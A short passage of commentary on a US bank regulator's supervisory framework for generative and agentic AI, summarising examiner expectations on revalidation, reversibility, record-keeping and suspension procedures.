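On 4 November, the OCC partly filled that gap with a framework for its examiners, which covers generative and agentic AI under the name "Super Intelligence". It creates no new requirements for banks, but it shows what examiners may ask about. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough when model updates, prompts or third-party modifications can change a system's behaviour. Examiners may also consider how reversible an action is, how autonomous the system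 is and whether it relies on a third party's model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) adds that banks should consider keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, and having procedures to suspend the system or reverse the harm. A bank with an agent like the retailer's would therefore not break a specific rule by skipping the before-and-after tests, but it might struggle to show an examiner how it would notice that the agent had changed.
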